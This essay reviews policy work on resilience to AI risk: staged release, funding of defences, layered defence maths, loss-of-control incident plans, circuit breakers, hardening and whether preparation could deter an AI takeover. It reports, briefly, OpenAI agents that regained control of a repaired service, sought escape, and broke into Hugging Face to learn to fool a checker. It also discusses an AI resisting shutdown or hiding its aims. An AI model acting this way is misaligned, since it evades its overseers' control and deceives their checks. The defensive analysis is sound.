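Defenders might do better if they got new models first. Suppose selected defenders get a new model four months before attackers get one that is just as good. A hospital that needs nine months to repair its systems would be exposed for five months, rather than the nine it would face if everyone got the model at once. With help that cuts the repair time to three months, it would finish before attackers got their model.

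Restrictions and resilience therefore work best together. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with supporters of non-proliferation mainly about how long restrictions can last, which they think is a few months at most. If restrictions could last ten years, they would deserve a much larger share of the effort.

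Some defences don't depend on speed. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so suppliers can help prevent an attack by screening orders, whichever AI model the attacker uses. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so if 95 out of 100 do, the other five may matter most.

### Who should pay?

Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. A critic would object that if a company releases a model that makes attacks easier, hospitals and taxpayers have to pay for the extra defences while the company keeps the revenue.

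When AI companies don't have to pay for the defences their models make necessary, they may release models that leave society worse off. Suppose a company expects to earn £200 million from a model and its customers gain another £50 million, while everyone else has to spend £300 million on new defences. Society loses £50 million, but the company will still release the model. If it had to pay for the defences, it would withhold the model or find a cheaper way to make it safe.

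Jackson describes the same problem among companies that merely use AI. One company's badly controlled agent can harm its suppliers and customers, who had no say in how it was set up. Companies may also hesitate to protect themselves if they expect to be harmed by another company's carelessness anyway. He suggests that insurers and clear liability rules could give companies a reason to be careful.

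However, liability may be hard to enforce after a cyberattack, because it may be impossible to prove which AI model the attackers used, or that they would have failed without it. A tax on AI companies would not require this proof. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest such a tax to support journalism and the arts, and a government could pay for hospital security in the same way.

The public should probably still pay part of the cost, because backup power also helps in storms and better preparation for pandemics would save lives even if no terrorist ever used AI. The case for charging developers is strongest for defences that nobody would need without their products.

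### Does resilience excuse faster development?

Society's defences could encourage AI developers to take more risks, just as a flood wall can encourage people to build more houses behind it. A company could argue that it no longer needs to hold back a risky model because hospitals and power companies have prepared for it.

An argument for resilience can easily become an argument for racing. Jackson's paper lists support for "national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" among the benefits of resilience. He says that he isn't arguing against prevention, and that many of his measures concern how people use AI rather than how fast companies develop it. But if a government spends money on resilience so that its companies can race, some of the added safety will be lost because the companies will take more risks.

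The two policies don't have to go together. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include resilience in a programme that also prepares the government to slow the riskiest AI research if it crosses certain thresholds. They are unsure whether slowing this research would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that are cheap or useful even if the danger never appears.

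A government could also make a model's release depend on tested defences. For example, it could forbid the general release of a model that can break into grid controllers until 90% of power companies have withstood a staged attack. Developers would then have a reason to help the power companies, since fixing weaknesses sooner would mean an earlier release. But a few slow power companies could hold up a useful product, and the rule wouldn't bind a developer in another country. The 90% target would also leave one power company in ten unprepared.

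## Does resilience help against a catastrophe that allows no second try?

Most methods in resilience research depend on being able to try again after a failure. A power company that fails a staged attack can repair its weaknesses and repeat the test, engineers review an outage once it is over, and accident investigators interview survivors. In aviation this has worked very well, but slowly. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak puts the current rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights. But deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, and Barak doesn't think AI developers have that long.

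Learning from failure is much riskier when any failure could end civilisation. Suppose an industry needs 100 accidents to learn how to run a technology safely, and each has a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all 100 accidents is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

People can also learn from near misses, small failures and other technologies, but only if a large failure would resemble them. Steven Byrnes describes engineers who got a spacecraft sensor right the first time because they knew what conditions it would face, but nobody knows that about a far more capable AI. The usual measure, which adds up lost function over time, doesn't help either, because the loss from a permanent catastrophe never stops growing.

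### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences against such a catastrophe into three layers:

- **Prevention** stops a catastrophe from starting.
- **Response** stops it from becoming global.
- **Survival** stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery.

They call the last layer "resilience", but that is a much narrower use of the word than most of the field's.

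A threat causes extinction only if it gets past all three. Let *c* be the chance that it gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past survival. The chance of extinction is their product. With invented numbers:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e* = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500

Halving any one factor halves the risk, to one in 1,000. But equal cuts in percentage points can reduce the risk by different amounts. Cutting *c* by five points, from 10% to 5%, halves the risk, while cutting *g* by five points, from 20% to 15%, reduces it by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given amount of money.

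When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is usually hard. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, almost nothing can keep the damage local, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out.

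### When the danger keeps acting

The formula is correct only if each factor is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. An analyst who estimates the factors separately can easily forget this.

Suppose half of all dangerous AI systems are too weak to get past any layer. The other half get past prevention 20% of the time, response 40% and survival 20%. The averages are 10%, 20% and 10%, as before, so the analyst calculates a risk of 0.002. The true figure is four times as high:

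0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008

Any AI that gets past prevention must be one of the stronger ones, so it is also more likely to get past the other layers.

An AI could also keep weakening those layers after the first harm. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI might anticipate people's plans and interfere with them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an *agency risk*. In their example, an AI improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Its speed would leave few chances to respond. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out how improving one layer can help or harm another.

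This matters most for survival, because the best-known protections work against dangers that don't search for people. *No Place to Hide* compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and several other catastrophes. No place is resilient to all of them, but Australia does well against the widest range. Isolation and the ability to grow enough food help. The study doesn't cover AI, and remoteness would protect an island less against an opponent that knows where it is.

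*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether even nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone. But a catastrophe can be permanent without killing everyone. If people survived under the lasting control of an AI, the formula would count this as a success. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* avoids this problem by having the last layer protect humanity's long-term potential rather than just its survival.

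### A refinery engineer's case for prevention

The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published in December 2025 thinks response and survival would probably fail against a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. This is the engineer's view, not MIRI's. The essay starts from the *risk matrix*, a grid that refineries use to compare dangers by how likely they are in a year and how bad they would be. Likelihood is usually divided by factors of ten, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000. If a danger falls in the worst part of the grid and nobody can reduce it, the company may shut the plant down.

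According to the engineer, the largest risk that a well-run US refinery routinely accepts from a single source is roughly a one in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The average American's risk of dying in a car crash is similar. People sometimes accept much higher risks. NASA, for example, allows a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission.

For AI, the engineer uses the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The essay compares this with a story about the physicist Arthur Compton, quoted from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton reportedly decided to leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. A 5% chance is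 about 17,000 times as high.

The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Even in the best case, the remaining risk would be 50 in a million, well above Compton's limit.

These numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. Refineries have years of data on their equipment, and Compton's colleagues could calculate from known physical laws, but the survey recorded opinions. It also covered the whole field of AI, not one project in one year. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. But even if the survey's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still exceed Compton's limit.

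The comparison supports the claim that the risk is too high, but it doesn't show which layer should reduce it. The engineer's further claim, that people mostly couldn't limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence, is a judgement about what such an AI could do. In the formula, that judgement puts *g* and *e* both close to 1, so by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' own rule, the money should go to prevention.

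Someone who is unsure whether the engineer is right still has a strong reason to favour prevention. Suppose there is a 50% chance that *g* × *e* is 1 and a 50% chance that it is 0.02, as in the first example. If *c* is 0.1, the risk is:

0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.051

Halving *c* would remove 0.0255 of this. Halving *g* in the case where response can work would remove only 0.0005, because nearly all the risk comes from the case where it can't. Prevention would have to be about 51 times as expensive for the two to be equally good value. This comparison counts only extinction, though, and a better response would also save lives in smaller disasters.

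### Barak's case for detection and defence

Barak argues that detection is more important than prevention against people who misuse AI, such as someone trying to build a biological weapon. By prevention he means an AI model's refusal to answer harmful requests, so his view is less opposed to the previous one than it sounds.

His argument depends on who has to succeed every time. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. But if the weapon takes 50 requests to design and the company has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the odds favour the defender, because the company has a 92% chance of noticing at least one.

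This is a good argument about misuse, provided that someone investigates the alarms. Monitoring also has drawbacks, since many people who ask about dangerous biology have good reasons, and Barak acknowledges a tension between monitoring and privacy. But the argument doesn't answer the engineer, because police can arrest a person who sets off an alarm, while an alarm about a hostile superintelligence is useful only if people can still stop the system.

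Another of Barak's arguments does address that problem. He thinks humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad aims, because the damage it can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. Similarly, if most of the world's AI computing power is working for defenders, they might contain a hostile AI as intelligent as their own. Barak adds that the largest attacks may be disproportionately difficult, because killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

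He concedes that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". His argument therefore depends on there being several superintelligent systems, on most of them having sound aims, and on intelligence not helping attackers much more than defenders. Having many systems also isn't enough if most are copies of one model and share its flaws.

The North Korean comparison is also better evidence against conquest than against destruction. A weak country with 50 nuclear bombs can't rule the world, but it can kill millions of people. Barak accepts that a hostile superintelligence could do massive harm.

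### Planning for an AI that has escaped control

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges AI developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes a more detailed plan. It builds on *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which sorts loss of control into degrees.

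Gruetzemacher first separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Only the costly cases need a response plan, because no response can work in the others. He then divides the costly cases by cause:

| | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene | An AI deliberately resists attempts to stop it |
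| **Response** | Automatic circuit breakers | A series of increasingly severe steps, each of which officials must authorise |
| **When it ends** | Soon after people find and remove the cause | Only after people verify that the threat is gone |
| **Most extreme measure** | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

These circuit breakers resemble the ones in software but can disconnect much larger systems. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a measurement goes outside its safe range. Gruetzemacher wants a broken circuit breaker to leave the AI disconnected, so that disabling the breaker doesn't help the AI continue. He wouldn't normally let an automatic system shut down a country's power, because a false alarm would do too much damage.

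If an adversarial AI that has been stopped can return when people restore the power or the network, they have to remove the threat first. Gruetzemacher calls this *threat neutralization*. OpenAI had a much smaller version of this problem in July, when agents regained control of the shared service the company had repaired.

It may also be hard at first to tell an accident from an adversary. OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in early July would have been a suitable response to an accident, but its agents were still looking for a way out. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his plan and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to distinguish the two kinds of incident. This gap leaves the plan incomplete, because it prescribes a different response to each.

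### Hardening the world and surviving a shutdown

One of the two kinds of preparation Gruetzemacher recommends is hardening, which is meant to make recovery possible, though still difficult, where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them unless a centre under human control regularly renews their permission to operate. Power stations could keep a physical switch that nobody can override through a network, and require two people to be present for a restart.

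Hardening could do more good than improving the response to cases that people can already manage. In the last calculation, suppose it turned a tenth of the hopeless cases into manageable ones. Their probability would fall from 50% to 45%, and the risk would become:

0.1 × (0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.02) ≈ 0.046

This removes about ten times as much risk as halving *g* did, although it still removes much less than halving *c*.

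The other kind of preparation makes an emergency shutdown less harmful. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks and power would kill 100,000 people, while an AI attack that nobody stopped would kill 10 million. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of an attack was above 1%. If stores of food, water and medicine reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Officials could then justify acting earlier and on weaker evidence. But if they always acted at 0.1%, nearly all their shutdowns would be false alarms, and each would still kill 10,000 people.

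Gruetzemacher calls these measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike slowing AI development or solving alignment. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, also thinks resilience is probably more tractable than prevention, because companies and countries are racing to build advanced AI. It wrote this while describing its own grant of $156,770 for research on how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI, so it isn't neutral.

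The claim holds for part of the plan. A company can install automatic limits in one data centre without waiting for anyone else, and emergency food would help in many disasters. But Gruetzemacher says that preparing for adversarial cases would be politically difficult. Hardening would need an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage the work. He also notes that no country has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Governments that haven't taken a step that would help in so many emergencies may not easily agree to install new switches in every power station.

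### Would preparation deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also argues that good preparation could deter an AI from trying to take control by making it less certain of success. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, leaving people in control at 30, and a failed attempt at 0. If it has a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 50 on average, so it tries. If preparation reduces the chance to 20%, an attempt is worth only 20, and the AI does better by leaving people in control.

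But an AI whose developers are about to replace it may have nothing to lose, and then even a 1% chance of success is better than not trying. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI in this position might take large risks. Founders Pledge suggests guaranteeing even an AI with bad aims some resources if it cooperates, which would give it something to lose. This would work only if the AI believed the promise.

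Deterrence also assumes that an AI would respond to better defences by giving up. It might instead hide its aims until it is stronger, or look for a way round the defences. The July attack gives a small reason for concern, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a program that they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. One incident with much weaker AI can't show what a superintelligence would do, but Gruetzemacher offers no experiment in which preparation deterred an AI.

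### What can intelligence not overcome?

The case for hardening relies heavily on work from RAND. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose basing safeguards on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, such as those set by physics and information theory (the mathematics of communication).

They imagine Alice sending Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. Against increasingly capable versions of AIvan, the defenders move their keys offline, block radio signals and use stronger encryption. Finally, they turn to the *one-time pad*. Suppose Alice wants to send 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and she and Bob have secretly tossed a coin. If it landed heads, she sends the opposite digit. If AIvan sees a 1, the answer could be "yes" with tails or "no" with heads, and both are equally likely, so extra intelligence can't help AIvan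 read the answer from that digit. A longer message needs a new secret toss for every digit.

Prediction has limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties, some of which cannot be removed, grow until the future is unpredictable. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring a million times more precisely extends a forecast by only six weeks. These limits make a complicated plan less certain to work, but they also make defence harder.

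AIvan can also ignore the encryption and trick Bob into revealing the message. In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critique of the RAND paper, someone signing as Otto points out that people have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm reached equipment that had no internet connection. Otto also thinks that the plan needs years of repeated testing, which a fast-improving AI might not allow, and that there are too many weapons, water supplies, vehicles and other systems to harden.

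Otto is more hopeful about requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI had a 50% chance of persuading any one person, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading ten people who each decided independently, and any of them might report the attempt. The chance is much higher if the same argument works on everybody. Otto notes that if hardening did work, it would protect people from a dangerous AI no matter who built it, even a developer who ignored every safety rule.

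Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their main claim as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect defence. Gruetzemacher goes further in his examples, assuming that systems that are secure today could resist a superintelligence. His claim that hardening can make recovery possible where it would otherwise be impossible depends on that assumption. The same measures could still help against weaker AI systems and human attackers.

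### Which disputes can evidence settle?

Much of the argument about preparation concerns facts that people can check. Inspectors can check whether a power station's manual switch works, and a government can find out how long hospitals and food suppliers could operate without a network. To test whether preparation is tractable, people can pick ten measures and count how many a government has paid for and tested after five years. Investigators can measure how many staged attempts at misuse a company detects and how quickly it acts.

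The dispute between Barak and the refinery engineer depends mainly on assumptions about AI capability. To resolve it, they would need to know how far one AI could get ahead of the others, how much intelligence helps attackers compared with defenders, and how likely most powerful systems are to have sound aims. Experiments on current AI can inform these assumptions but can't settle them, because both arguments are about future AI.

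The dispute over RAND's limits involves both mathematical facts and questions that researchers can test. The security of a one-time pad is a mathematical fact, provided that Alice and Bob keep their coin tosses secret and never reuse them. Whether an AI can persuade a group of ten people to reveal a secret can be tested with today's systems. If these systems succeed, relying on the group to keep the secret will probably fail against a superintelligence too, but if they don't, a more capable AI might still succeed.

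### Losing influence slowly

Loss of control can also happen without any attack or sudden failure, if institutions erode slowly until people can no longer run things themselves or agree to switch the AI off. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture" and classifies it as accidental loss of control. But he describes circuit breakers as a remedy for events that move too fast or systems that are too closely linked, and slow capture takes years.

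An alarm that responds only to sudden losses might never go off during a gradual decline. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its power grid without AI, and their number falls by 10% a year. A rule that triggers action after a 20% fall in one year would never apply, although only about 120 engineers would be left after 20 years. A rule that triggers action when the number falls below 500 would apply in the seventh year. A fixed minimum like this can prompt a response when no sudden event does.

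In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim explains how dependence can grow this way even without AI. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and animals to pull the plough, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers. If a farm needs three systems that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. With 50 such systems, it is about 39%. Backups can prevent this, but Manheim argues that engineers build them for the faults they expect, and that people can lose the ability to use the old methods. His wider claim, that technology makes collapse almost certain in the long run, is a hypothesis, and enough investment in sturdier technology could prove it wrong.

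Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which summarises work by Stix and colleagues, describes long-term changes that could lead society into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control. Growing dependence on AI may therefore also weaken people's response to a sudden crisis. For example, a government can't safely disconnect AI from the grid if nobody knows how to run the grid without it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish two reasons why large groups of people cause harm they don't want. In a *latent risk*, they don't know about the harm, as when builders used asbestos before its dangers were known. In a *commons risk*, they know but can't agree to stop. Slow loss of influence could start as a latent risk and become a commons risk. A hospital that realises its doctors are losing their skills may still rely on AI because its competitors do and training is expensive.

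Better measurement would help with the latent risk, but reducing a commons risk also requires an agreement. For example, regulators could require every hospital to treat some patients without AI each month, so that no hospital loses business by maintaining its doctors' skills. Such a rule would be harder to write for elections or the news media, where people could keep all their formal powers while relying on AI to tell them how to use those powers.
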